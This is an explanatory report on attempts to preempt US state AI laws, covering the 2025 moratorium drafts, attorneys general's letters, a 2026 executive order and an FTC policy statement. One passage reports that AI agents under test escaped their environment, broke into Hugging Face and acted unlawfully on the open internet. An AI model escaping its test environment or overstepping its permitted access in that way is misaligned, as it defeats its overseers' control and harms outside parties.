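# The risk of a regulatory vacuum from federal preemption of state AI laws

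## The attorneys general's argument and the case against it

In the United States, both Congress and the states can pass laws on artificial intelligence (AI). By December 2026 Congress still had no general AI statute, while many states had passed AI laws on subjects from deepfakes to hiring software. A federal statute can displace state law, which lawyers call federal preemption. Since 2025 members of Congress have tried to preempt state AI laws. The best-known attempt, a provision in the 2025 budget bill usually called the moratorium, would have stopped states from enforcing such laws for ten years without creating any federal AI rules. State attorneys general of both parties argued that this would create a regulatory vacuum, in which state rules no longer apply and no adequate federal rules replace them.

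A vacuum in this sense occurs only if federal law removes state protections and the remaining law is inadequate.

### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", whatever a state's own law provides. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer for lawmakers, describe the ways in which this works:

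- **Express preemption:** Congress writes into a statute that states may not enforce some class of laws.
- **Field preemption:** a court infers that federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to add anything. Nuclear safety is an example.
- **Conflict preemption:** a company cannot obey the federal and the state rule at once, or the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

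Courts infer field and conflict preemption mostly from existing federal regulation. There is no general federal AI statute, so courts have little basis for inferring either, and displacing state AI laws wholesale would require Congress to preempt them expressly.

Congress can also choose how much state law to displace. It can set a floor, a federal minimum that overrides weaker state rules and leaves stronger ones in force, or a ceiling, which bars states from going further. It can add a savings clause, which lists the state laws the statute does not preempt. Courts sometimes read preemptive statutes narrowly, on the presumption that Congress does not override the states' traditional powers over health and safety unless it clearly means to. But the Supreme Court has invoked that presumption inconsistently, as Adkins and colleagues note, and several federal appeals courts have stopped applying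 it to express preemption, so a state could not count on courts to read a vague clause in its favor.

### What the states had passed by 2025

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, who enforces consumer-protection law and sues companies on behalf of residents. Attorneys general know the harms firsthand because their offices take the complaints. They also have a stake in the outcome, because preemption would take away statutes they enforce.

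The National Association of Attorneys General listed the main kinds of state AI law in November 2025. States had acted against AI-generated explicit images and deepfakes that mislead voters or consumers. Some protected renters from landlords' rent-setting algorithms, restricted spam calls and texts, or required companies to disclose when a customer is dealing with an AI system. Twenty states had comprehensive privacy laws, most of which let people opt out of high-risk automated decisions and require businesses to assess the risks of the systems that make them. States were already enforcing some of the criminal laws, and the Idaho Attorney General's Office reported the state's first conviction under its new felony of making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

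A smaller group of laws imposes duties on the companies that build or deploy AI. Colorado's law aims to prevent discrimination by AI in housing, employment and education. California had gone furthest, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). From 2026, companies there would have to disclose information about their training data, and major developers would have to explain how they plan to mitigate catastrophic risks from their most advanced models.

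The two sides often have different laws in mind. The attorneys general lead with deepfakes and robocalls, while supporters of preemption talk about laws in Colorado and California and the audits that New York might require of AI developers.

### The letter of May 2025

On 16 May 2025, two days after a House committee approved the moratorium, forty attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders to oppose it. Their argument runs in four steps:

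1. Congress had not dealt with the harms that AI was already causing, so the states had.
2. The moratorium would make those state laws unenforceable, and would stop the bills that legislatures were still debating.
3. It offered no federal scheme to replace or supplement them.
4. Residents would therefore have no protection from the harms in question.

Their examples included the laws on explicit deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and opt-outs from automated decisions. They wrote that imposing a broad moratorium while Congress failed to act "is irresponsible and deprives consumers of reasonable protections" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025).

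Steps one and three are close to matters of record, and step two depends on the provision's wording. Step four also assumes that no other law could do what the threatened laws did. Frazier and Thierer (2025) reject that assumption in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a defence of the provision for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They argue that general consumer-protection and civil-rights law would still apply to AI.

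The attorneys general who signed the letter accepted that AI raises national-security questions that belong to the federal government, and said they wanted the country to lead in the technology. They asked that any federal regime include concurrent enforcement power, meaning that a state attorney general could bring cases under the federal law alongside the federal agency. This request bears on the regulatory vacuum because a federal rule with too few people to enforce it would only partly fill it.

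All 22 Democratic state attorneys general signed, as did 15 of the 28 Republican ones, including those of Ohio, Tennessee and Arkansas. The Senate later rejected the moratorium 99 to 1.

### How the demands and the coalition changed

The attorneys general wrote again in November 2025, amid reports that lawmakers might add a similar ban to the annual defence bill. They did so again in September 2026, after AI agents broke into outside computer systems.

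| Letter | Signers | States with a Democratic attorney general | States with a Republican attorney general | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2025 | 40 | 22 | 15 | Reject the moratorium; share enforcement of any federal law |
| 25 November 2025 | 36 | 21 | 11 | Keep a ban out of the defence bill; work with states on federal protections |
| September 2026 | 26 | 23 | 1 | Regulate AI developers now; do not preempt state law |

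*The remaining signers represent the District of Columbia and US territories.*

The November letter kept the structure of the May letter but focused on different harms, giving chatbots a prominent place. The signers wrote of AI outputs "plunging individuals into spirals of mental illness, suicide, self-harm, and violence", as Inside Investigator reported, and of AI companions that drew children into sexual role-play. They added that a constantly changing technology needs quick responses, and that fifty states trying different rules can learn from one another. Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, one of the letter's leaders, said Congress cannot neglect to write safeguards of its own "and then block the states from stepping up", according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban* (2025). Congress left the provision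 out of the final defence law, according to the National Law Review.

Despite their common position, the attorneys general disagreed about preemption itself. Idaho's Raúl Labrador, a Republican who had not signed in May, objected to Washington "telling a state what it can and cannot do" to protect its citizens. That objection would apply even if the federal substitute were good. Colorado's Phil Weiser held nearly the opposite view. His separate letter, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, called it appropriate for Congress to preempt state regulation, provided that the federal framework was robust and that states could help enforce it. Weiser acknowledged that state action risked "a patchwork quilt of obligations" and named Colorado's own AI law as a source of unnecessary cost. He rejected a broad ban with no federal framework to replace state rules. This is the clearest form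 of the vacuum argument, because it depends entirely on whether a substitute exists.

By September 2026 the attorneys general were asking for much more. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged that their own agents had also reached the open internet and acted unlawfully. In a new letter, the attorneys general called for federal oversight of safety testing, a government-led incident response process with public findings, and international cooperation to pace AI development, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). They also wanted safety decisions to be made by experienced leaders free of pressure to maximise profit. Finally, they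 asked that state laws not be preempted and that state officials have full authority to enforce the federal ones.

In 2025 the attorneys general mainly wanted to stop Congress from removing state law, the first condition of a vacuum. In 2026 their emphasis moved to the second, the lack of a federal rule, and they conceded that state law could not make up for it. "Although we are working to hold frontier AI labs accountable under existing state laws," they wrote, federal oversight was "urgently needed to prevent future disasters" (ABC News, *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks*, 2026). If they are right, the most advanced systems already operate in a partial vacuum, even though every state law is still in force.

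The coalition also narrowed. ABC News counted 23 states, though its own list of signers has 24, and of those only Oklahoma had a Republican attorney general. Virginia signed too, but a Democrat had taken over the office there in January 2026. The 2026 letter called for federal control over the pace of AI development, which goes well beyond opposing a ban on state laws. An official could easily oppose the ban but refuse to sign this letter, so the smaller coalition doesn't show that Republicans changed their minds on preemption. Still, the broad bipartisan support in 2025 was only for opposing the ban. Colorado's signature is odd because Weiser had been willing to accept preemption in exchange for a strong federal law, and the 2026 letter ruled out that trade.

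### Preemption with nothing in its place

Legal scholars described this situation well before anyone proposed it for AI. In *Null Preemption*, Nash (2010) used the term "null preemption" for cases in which the federal government blocks state regulation and also chooses not to regulate. In the main example, the Environmental Protection Agency refused to let states set greenhouse-gas standards for cars and argued that it could not, or would not, set its own. The Supreme Court rejected the agency's arguments, but two years later the agency had still not acted.

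Nash thinks such voids are rarely justified. States have a sovereign prerogative to protect their citizens, and Nash argues that null preemption offends it even where the case for regulating is weak. More often, in Nash's view, the case is not weak, and the state and federal governments simply disagree about whether regulation is worthwhile. Nash would accept a void, for example, where the federal government is trying to prevent spillovers (costs that one state's rules impose on people elsewhere) and national regulation would cost more than it is worth.

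Glicksman (2007), in *Nothing is Real*, reached a similar position from climate law, with a somewhat wider exception. Glicksman argues that Congress should not preempt state rules where it has decided not to regulate, unless those rules would inappropriately harm other states or unless federal policy works best with no regulation at all. Glicksman adds that courts should never infer field preemption from a clash of policies when no federal regulation exists.

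Both scholars worry a good deal about agencies and courts creating a regulatory void without clear instruction from Congress. That concern does not apply to a moratorium that Congress explicitly enacts. Their case against such a statute then depends only on whether the exceptions apply, and the best arguments for preempting state AI laws can be read as claims that they do.

### The case for preemption

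Spillover is probably the strongest argument for preemption. A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere. If New York requires changes in how the developer builds or tests that model, customers in Ohio also get the changed model and pay part of the cost, though they have no vote in New York. Large states with many AI companies could in effect set national policy. Rules on model development therefore fit the exceptions in Nash and Glicksman well, but laws against sexual deepfakes and limits on rent-setting software fit them poorly because a state can apply those to conduct within its borders. Spillovers support preempting some state AI laws but give little reason to preempt them all.

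Another argument for preemption is that a company operating nationally must follow a patchwork of differing state rules. Frazier and Thierer point out that legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. They cite two bills then pending in New York and Illinois, each with its own reporting requirements and outside audits, and argue that such costs "quickly add up", especially for small laboratories and startups. Unlike a startup, a large company can spread the cost of a compliance department over many customers. Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted national standards instead of fifty sets of rules.

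Differing state AI laws could plausibly burden startups, and Weiser's admission about Colorado lends this some support because he opposes the moratorium. But Frazier and Thierer do not estimate how much a firm spends to comply with these differing laws. The number of bills is a poor measure of that burden, since most bills never become law and many that do require nothing of an AI startup. Without a measured cost, nobody can weigh the patchwork of state laws against the protections that a moratorium would remove.

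Frazier and Thierer also appeal to precedent. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996 Congress stopped states from blocking entry into telecommunications, and in the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 it barred discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. In both cases Congress preempted state laws without creating a new regulatory regime, and the internet flourished. But the laws it displaced were barriers to entry and taxes. State AI laws are mostly meant to prevent injury, so removing them exposes the public to a different kind of harm. Other precedents on the same list, such as drugs and medical devices, support the opposite conclusion, because federal safety standards replace the state ones in those areas.

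Supporters of preemption also cite competition with China. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reported that President Trump asked Congress in November 2025 for "one Federal Standard" and warned that China would otherwise catch up. A draft executive order from the same month stated that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win. The attorneys general claimed that a moratorium would instead put the country behind by preventing states from acting. Neither side offered measurements to support its claim. The competition argument is strongest against state laws that impose duties on developers of advanced models, but it is hard to see how a state law against scam calls would help China.

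Finally, supporters told Congress that a pause would give it time. Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort to Block State AI* describes their view that Washington could build a national framework before the states' rules settle into fifty separate systems. But a pause would also weaken Congress's incentive to act. The companies that want a national standard want it largely because state laws differ, so they would have much less reason to press for a federal law if Congress blocked the state laws first. The legal scholar Roderick Hills, whom Adkins and colleagues cite, argues more generally that state regulation makes Congress a more honest and accountable regulator.

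The promise of a later framework is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Nash's example of a justified void requires that the burdens of national regulation outweigh its benefits, and anyone who wants a pause so that Congress can regulate has already accepted that they do not. That leaves them defending a temporary void, which becomes harder to justify the longer it lasts, and ten years is a long time in AI.

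## What the 2025 moratorium would have removed

The attorneys general warned that the moratorium would make state AI laws unenforceable. Which laws it would have covered depended on its wording, which Republicans in Congress rewrote several times between May and July 2025. Under every version, states could have kept their AI laws and passed new ones, but could not have enforced them until the moratorium expired.

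### The House's ten-year ban

The U.S. House of Representatives passed the first version of the moratorium on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The moratorium was section 43201 of *HR 1*, the budget bill, which also set aside $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with AI. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce.

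The definitions were broad. An AI system was any tool that runs even partly on AI. An automated decision system was any computational process, whether machine learning or ordinary statistics, that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". Credit scoring fits that definition, and the software that ranks posts in a social media feed arguably does too.

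The bill then listed what states could still enforce:

- laws whose main purpose and effect is to help people deploy AI, for example by speeding up permits;
- requirements under federal law, or under a "generally applicable" state law that treats AI like other systems with comparable functions;
- reasonable, cost-based fees and bonds that treat AI like comparable systems;
- any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty.

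The House added the criminal exception late, along with the words about interstate commerce. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, an analysis for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) judged that those words would probably have preserved states' rules for their own agencies. Haykel rated two other laws as likely to be blocked: Illinois's ban on AI that discriminates in hiring, and Utah's requirement that businesses disclose some uses of generative AI. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *The State AI Laws Likeliest To Be Blocked by a Moratorium* that Colorado's AI law was also in the "likely" group.

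Haykel's group opposed the moratorium, but the moratorium's supporters did not really dispute this point. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who defended the moratorium, wrote that it clearly covered rules that explicitly mention AI. His comment appears in Hendrix's (2025) collection, *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, writes in *AI Federalism* (2025) that Congress had previously preempted state law without replacing it, but never on this scale. Bullock compares the moratorium with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which blocked state laws on airlines' rates, routes and services but left states free to regulate airport zoning, pilot licences and liability for damaged luggage. The moratorium's equivalent would have been a ban on nearly every state law about aeroplanes.

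### Why "generally applicable" decides the size of the gap

The main dispute was over laws that do not mention AI. If the exception for generally applicable law was wide, fraud, civil-rights and product-liability law would have stayed in force, and the moratorium would have left a gap only where a state needed a rule made for AI. A narrow exception would have extended the gap to laws that states have enforced for decades.

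In Hendrix's collection, Thierer, whose defence of the ban relies on general law, read the exceptions broadly. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union disagreed because the House text joined the exceptions, apart from the one for criminal penalties, with "and". Read literally, the text exempted a civil law only if it met every condition, including the one about helping to deploy AI, which is not the purpose of civil-rights and privacy statutes.

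Venzke's reading is grammatically correct, but it would leave the exception for generally applicable law with almost nothing to protect, and courts usually try to avoid such interpretations. The Senate's 5 June draft kept the "and", but the 29 June draft replaced it with "or" in the relevant place, so this objection no longer applied.

The House version of the moratorium protected a general law only if the law treated AI like other systems with "comparable functions". Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports argued that there may be no comparable system for some AI, because it does things no earlier technology could do, such as producing realistic deepfakes.

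Even without that phrase, lawyers cannot say exactly which laws are generally applicable. *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (Bullock, 2025) explains that they can safely say only that such a law does not single out AI. A legislature can write a law with AI in mind but never mention it, and an old law can burden AI much more than other technologies. Bullock found no cases that settle how courts would treat either kind of law, and expects courts to disagree.

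### The broadband version

Republicans were passing the budget bill through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Senate's Byrd rule bars reconciliation bills from containing provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore attached the ban to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which Congress had created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. The programme had already committed $42.45 billion to the states.

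The 5 June draft, published by the campaign group TCAI in *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), kept the ten-year term and most of the House's wording, and added $500 million to the BEAD broadband program. It dropped the test of comparable functions and listed common law, the law made by judges' decisions, as an example of generally applicable law. That probably made the exception a little wider.

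But the new draft also dropped the exception for criminal penalties. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, gives the example of a Utah law that extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images. The House text would have protected prosecutions under that law. Under the Senate text, prosecutors would have had to argue that a provision about AI-generated images was generally applicable.

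Cruz's committee described the ban as a condition that a state could avoid by declining the money, but the draft did not clearly say so. The Center for American Progress (2025) pointed out in *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients* that the draft's central sentence barred every "eligible entity", meaning every state, from enforcing AI laws; the clauses about money only added a penalty.

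On 25 June the committee released a version that called the ban a "temporary pause" and tied it more closely to the funding. The Center for American Progress reported that this satisfied the Senate parliamentarian, who rules on such questions. Cruz's committee now said the ban would bind a state "if-and only if" it chose to take some of the new $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*.

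Taking that money still carried a large risk. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, noted that the Commerce Department could withdraw "grant funds" from a state that broke the terms, and that nothing limited this to the new funds. An equal split of the $500 million would have given each state $10 million. Utah already had $317 million in BEAD money, according to a Senate Commerce Committee memo opposing the provision. A state that valued its AI laws therefore had good reason to refuse the new money and keep them in force. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the Commerce Secretary could pressure states into accepting. If so, the choice would have been much less free than Cruz said.

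### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had planned to strip the moratorium from the bill. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect musicians from unauthorised copies of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a new draft, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*. It cut the moratorium from ten years to five and applied it only to states that took the new money. It also named several kinds of generally applicable law, including laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and a person's voice or likeness.

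The draft then required such laws to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), a commentary published that night, argued that this qualification probably defeated the purpose of the list. A comma separates the qualification from the examples before it, which suggests that it applies to all of them. Almost all the companies that a voice-copying law burdens are AI companies, so its burden is likely to be disproportionate.

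R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* treated the list simply as added examples of exempt laws. Arnold and Bullock's reading fits the text better, because the new words had to restrict something. Among opponents, Cantwell and a coalition of more than 130 organisations overstated the point by saying that states would have to prove the absence of an undue burden. The draft does not specify who has to prove what.

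### Four laws under the three drafts

The drafts are easier to compare when applied to particular laws. California had not yet passed SB 53, the last law in the table, in June 2025, but each ban would have covered laws passed while it was in force.

| State law | House ban (May) | Senate Commerce draft (5 June) | Blackburn-Cruz draft (29 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fraud statute | Survives | Survives | Survives |
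| Privacy law's opt-out from automated decisions | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain, more likely to fall |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably falls |
| California's SB 53 | Falls | Falls | Falls |

*These are the likeliest readings; no court ever interpreted the drafts. The last column applies only to states that accepted the new broadband money.*

An ordinary fraud statute is about as general as a law can be, because it forbids deceiving customers whether a salesman or a chatbot does it. The House draft also separately protected criminal fraud charges. Under the 29 June draft, a company could still have argued that a particular use of the statute unduly burdened AI. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, feared that this argument could defeat even long-standing common law. Arnold and Bullock thought that unlikely,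 since such general law rarely burdens AI more than anything else.

It is less clear whether the moratorium would have removed the privacy opt-out. Texas lets residents refuse "solely automated" profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The Texas privacy law as a whole is not about AI, but this right applies only to automated processing, which the drafts' definition of an automated decision system largely covers. Haykel rated the law as possibly void. A court could uphold it by reading the moratorium to cover only laws mainly about AI, though Haykel thinks the moratorium's plain wording supports a broader reading. Arnold and Bullock add that the burden test made data-protection laws more vulnerable.

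Seventeen states have such an opt-out, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. Cantwell's list of threatened laws also includes limits on automatic telephone diallers, including one that Arkansas passed in 1981. That example is weaker, because a machine that just dials a list of numbers hardly makes the kind of decision that the definitions describe.

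The ELVIS Act forbids copying an artist's voice by any technological means, so its text does not single out AI, though Tennessee passed it because AI had made such copying easy. Bullock uses it as the standard example of a law that might or might not qualify for a plain exception for generally applicable law. With the burden test added, the exception probably would not have covered it. Blackburn's compromise may therefore have protected Tennessee's law less than the drafts she objected to, if Tennessee had accepted the federal money.

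SB 53 imposes transparency duties on developers of the most advanced models and protects whistleblowers. Bullock expects that a court would not call it generally applicable, because it places new requirements specifically on AI companies. None of the other exceptions fits it either. For laws like this, the drafts differed only in how long the ban would last and, under the last draft, whether California could avoid the ban by refusing the money.

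### Enforcement by companies

Companies could probably have sued to enforce the ban. Bullock and Arnold point out that the text flatly prohibited states from enforcing AI laws and did not make loss of funding the only penalty. Courts had read similar language in the Airline Deregulation Act as letting private parties sue to block state enforcement, notably in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992).

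According to Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, a company that expected a lawsuit from a state could ask a federal court to declare that the moratorium blocked the suit, and one already sued could raise the moratorium as a defence. They thought that letting companies do this broke the Senate's budget rules, and that adding a sentence making loss of the new funding a state's only penalty would solve the problem.

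With private enforcement, uncertainty over the meaning of "generally applicable" would have weakened state law. A company could have challenged a statute that was likely to survive and delayed its enforcement while the courts decided, and a few years of litigation would have taken up much of a five-year pause. Cantwell also warned that the moratorium would hurt families' lawsuits against social media companies. That is less certain, because the ban restrained states and local governments, not families. But the drafts listed civil liability among the requirements that a state law could not impose on AI unless an exception applied, so companies would have had a basis for arguing that the ban blocked such lawsuits.

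### How the moratorium failed

By late June the provision had opponents in both parties. Seventeen Republican governors had written to the Senate against it, as had the attorneys general. Some supporters of preemption also disliked the method. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed a pause on state AI laws but thought tying it to broadband policy was risky, according to the center's *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium to BEAD* (2025).

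The compromise lasted about a day. Axios (2025) reported that critics immediately objected to the burden test and that Blackburn's office confirmed the deal was off. Alvarez quotes Blackburn as saying the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She also said that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed preemptive federal laws on children's online safety and privacy. Like Colorado's Weiser, she did not rule out preemption once a federal substitute existed.

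On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment that struck the moratorium from the bill. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the result "a clear rejection" of the federal effort. It was a clear rejection of that provision, but nearly all of the moratorium's own supporters in the Senate must have voted to remove it, so the count is weak evidence of how many senators oppose preemption in general. Alvarez, a firm opponent of the moratorium, says it failed because of how it was drafted to fit the budget rules, not because almost every senator opposed a ban on state AI laws. Her account is more believable because she had every reason to claim a bigger victory. Cruz promised to bring the idea back and included it in a legislative framework in September.

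### The defence bill

The next attempt came within five months. On 17 November 2025, news broke that House Republican leaders were considering using the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as essential to pass, to preempt state AI laws. President Trump backed the idea the next day, and by Bullock's account the push to insert a provision began on 20 November. Four days later, its sponsors had still not published the text, so outsiders could not check which state laws it would block or whether it offered any federal rules in return.

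The defence bill does not go through reconciliation, so a version containing preemption needed 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Republicans would have had to win over about seven Democrats. Bullock predicted that the attempt would fail, and Congress left preemption out of the final law. He expected later attempts to face the same obstacle, because Democrats were unlikely to support a ban on state laws without some federal AI policy in return. He proposes that Congress preempt state laws only on the issues its own policy covers. If it required transparency from frontier developers and protected their whistleblowers, for instance, it could preempt the corresponding parts of SB 53 and leave state laws on self-driving cars alone.

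## Attempts to displace state laws without Congress

On 11 December 2025, as Congress was finishing the defence bill without a preemption clause, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directs federal agencies to challenge and discourage state AI laws until Congress passes a national standard.

The order's text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives three reasons for displacing state laws: they differ from state to state, some require companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and some regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. It singles out only Colorado's 2024 act against discrimination by AI, which, according to the order, "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal outcomes between groups.

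### Why an executive order cannot void a state law

The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law. *The Coming AI Preemption War*, by the law firm Manatt, explains that an executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials and does not preempt state law on its own. Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations only where Congress has given them the power to do so. Otherwise the administration has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law.

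Trump's order therefore works by giving agencies tasks, most of them with deadlines.

| Task | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: set up a task force to sue states | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January |
| Commerce Department: publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Still unpublished in late June |
| Commerce Department: bar states on the list from some broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Notice not released as of 29 September |
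| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when federal law overrides state rules on AI outputs | 11 March 2026 | Proposed statement on 1 July |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | Dependent on the list |

The order also tells White House advisers to draft legislation for Congress that would preempt state AI laws. The advisers may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centres (apart from general permitting reforms) or a state's own use of AI. These exemptions do not apply to the lawsuits or the funding conditions, so a state could still face a federal challenge to a law that protects children.

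### The litigation task force

The US Attorney General created the task force in a one-page memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy, and its members include lawyers from the Solicitor General's office and the Civil Division. The department also has a Super Intelligence Task Force with a different job. In December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance, prepared with that group, on how prosecutors will judge companies' compliance programmes.

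The memo repeats the order's three grounds for suing, one of which is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. Courts have long held that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or excessively burden trade between states, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. An AI law that treats local and out-of-state developers alike would have a good chance of surviving a similar challenge.

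Another ground is that existing federal regulations preempt the state law. This is hard to argue because there are few federal regulations on AI. The last ground covers any state law that is "otherwise unlawful", which allows First Amendment claims, such as that a state is forcing developers to speak or restricting what their models may produce. Manatt describes the administration's constitutional theories as "powerful in the abstract but fragile or untested in application".

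### The missing list and the broadband money

The Commerce Department was supposed to list state laws that conflict with the president's policy and refer some of them to the task force. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that compel disclosures in violation of the Constitution. LawAI presumed that Colorado's act would be on it.

The list did not appear on time. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that Commerce had not completed or announced it. In late June the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, wrote that the department had published neither the list nor the broadband notice. Even a published list would not invalidate any state law. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* notes that the Justice Department would still have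 to sue and win an injunction, and that states could enforce their laws in the meantime.

The list matters more for federal money. Under the order, states with laws on the list would lose access to "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, the broadband programme to which senators had tried to attach the moratorium. These funds are for purposes other than building networks, such as mapping or helping people get online. They total as much as $21 billion, over forty times the $500 million offered in the Senate drafts of the moratorium.

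The Commerce Department's authority to impose this condition is doubtful. The Supreme Court requires Congress to state the conditions on federal grants clearly, and has said that they should relate to the purpose of the grant. The law that created BEAD is about internet access and does not mention state AI laws. The order seems written to address this objection, because it requires the notice to describe how differing AI laws threaten broadband projects. The order also limits the condition to what federal law allows.

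So far the department has not tested the point. On 6 March the head of the agency that runs BEAD postponed the guidance to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). The Commerce Secretary told senators in April to expect a plan within about two months, and in June the agency promised guidance "this summer". The agency still had not issued it on 29 September, when Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) described a letter from senators of both parties asking for it. The delay has weakened the threat, because a state gains nothing by giving up its AI laws to qualify for money that no state can yet spend.

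The order also calls for every federal agency to consider similar conditions on its discretionary grants. A state that already has a conflicting AI law could stay eligible by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while it receives the money. During the grant, the agreement would work much like the moratorium for that state.

### The FTC's theory of implied preemption

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), issued on 1 July, would apply this ban to AI in a new way. The statement assumes that people generally use AI systems to get accurate answers and predictions, as Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains. Under the proposed statement, a company that steers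 its system away from what users reasonably expect may therefore be deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with a state law.

If so, the state law would require what federal law forbids, which is conflict preemption. When the FTC (2026) announced the proposal, it named Colorado's act as an example and argued that federal law has "impliedly preempted" the act wherever the two conflict.

The premise is reasonable for some systems. A lender's model that predicts who will default can become less accurate if the lender adjusts it to even out approval rates between groups, and an applicant might not know about the adjustment. But the FTC accepts that a company may avoid deception by being truthful about what its model is meant to do. So a company could obey both laws by adjusting its model as the state requires and properly disclosing the adjustment. This undermines the claim that the laws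 conflict, at least where the state permits the disclosure. The FTC could still argue that the state law obstructs the purpose of Section 5, but Congress did not write that section to guarantee accurate AI.

EPIC (2026), a privacy-advocacy group, urged the FTC to withdraw the statement, arguing that the agency had not shown how obeying a state consumer-protection law deceives consumers and has no authority to preempt these laws. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, made a similar objection in a joint comment and added a First Amendment objection that the FTC would be deciding which AI outputs are accurate enough. The First Amendment objection is awkward for the administration because, if a model's outputs are protected speech when Colorado regulates them, they are also protected when the FTC does.

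A policy statement describes how an agency intends to enforce the law. It does not have the force of a regulation, and a court would decide for itself whether Section 5 preempts any state law. A company sued by a state could still cite the statement in its defence.

The FCC's task could have a larger effect, because a federal disclosure standard might replace state transparency laws. But the FCC regulates communications, and Congress has not clearly given it power over AI models. The FCC's deadline also runs from the publication of the Commerce list.

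### Colorado's law

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. It required developers and the businesses using these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature had postponed its effective date once, from February to June 2026.

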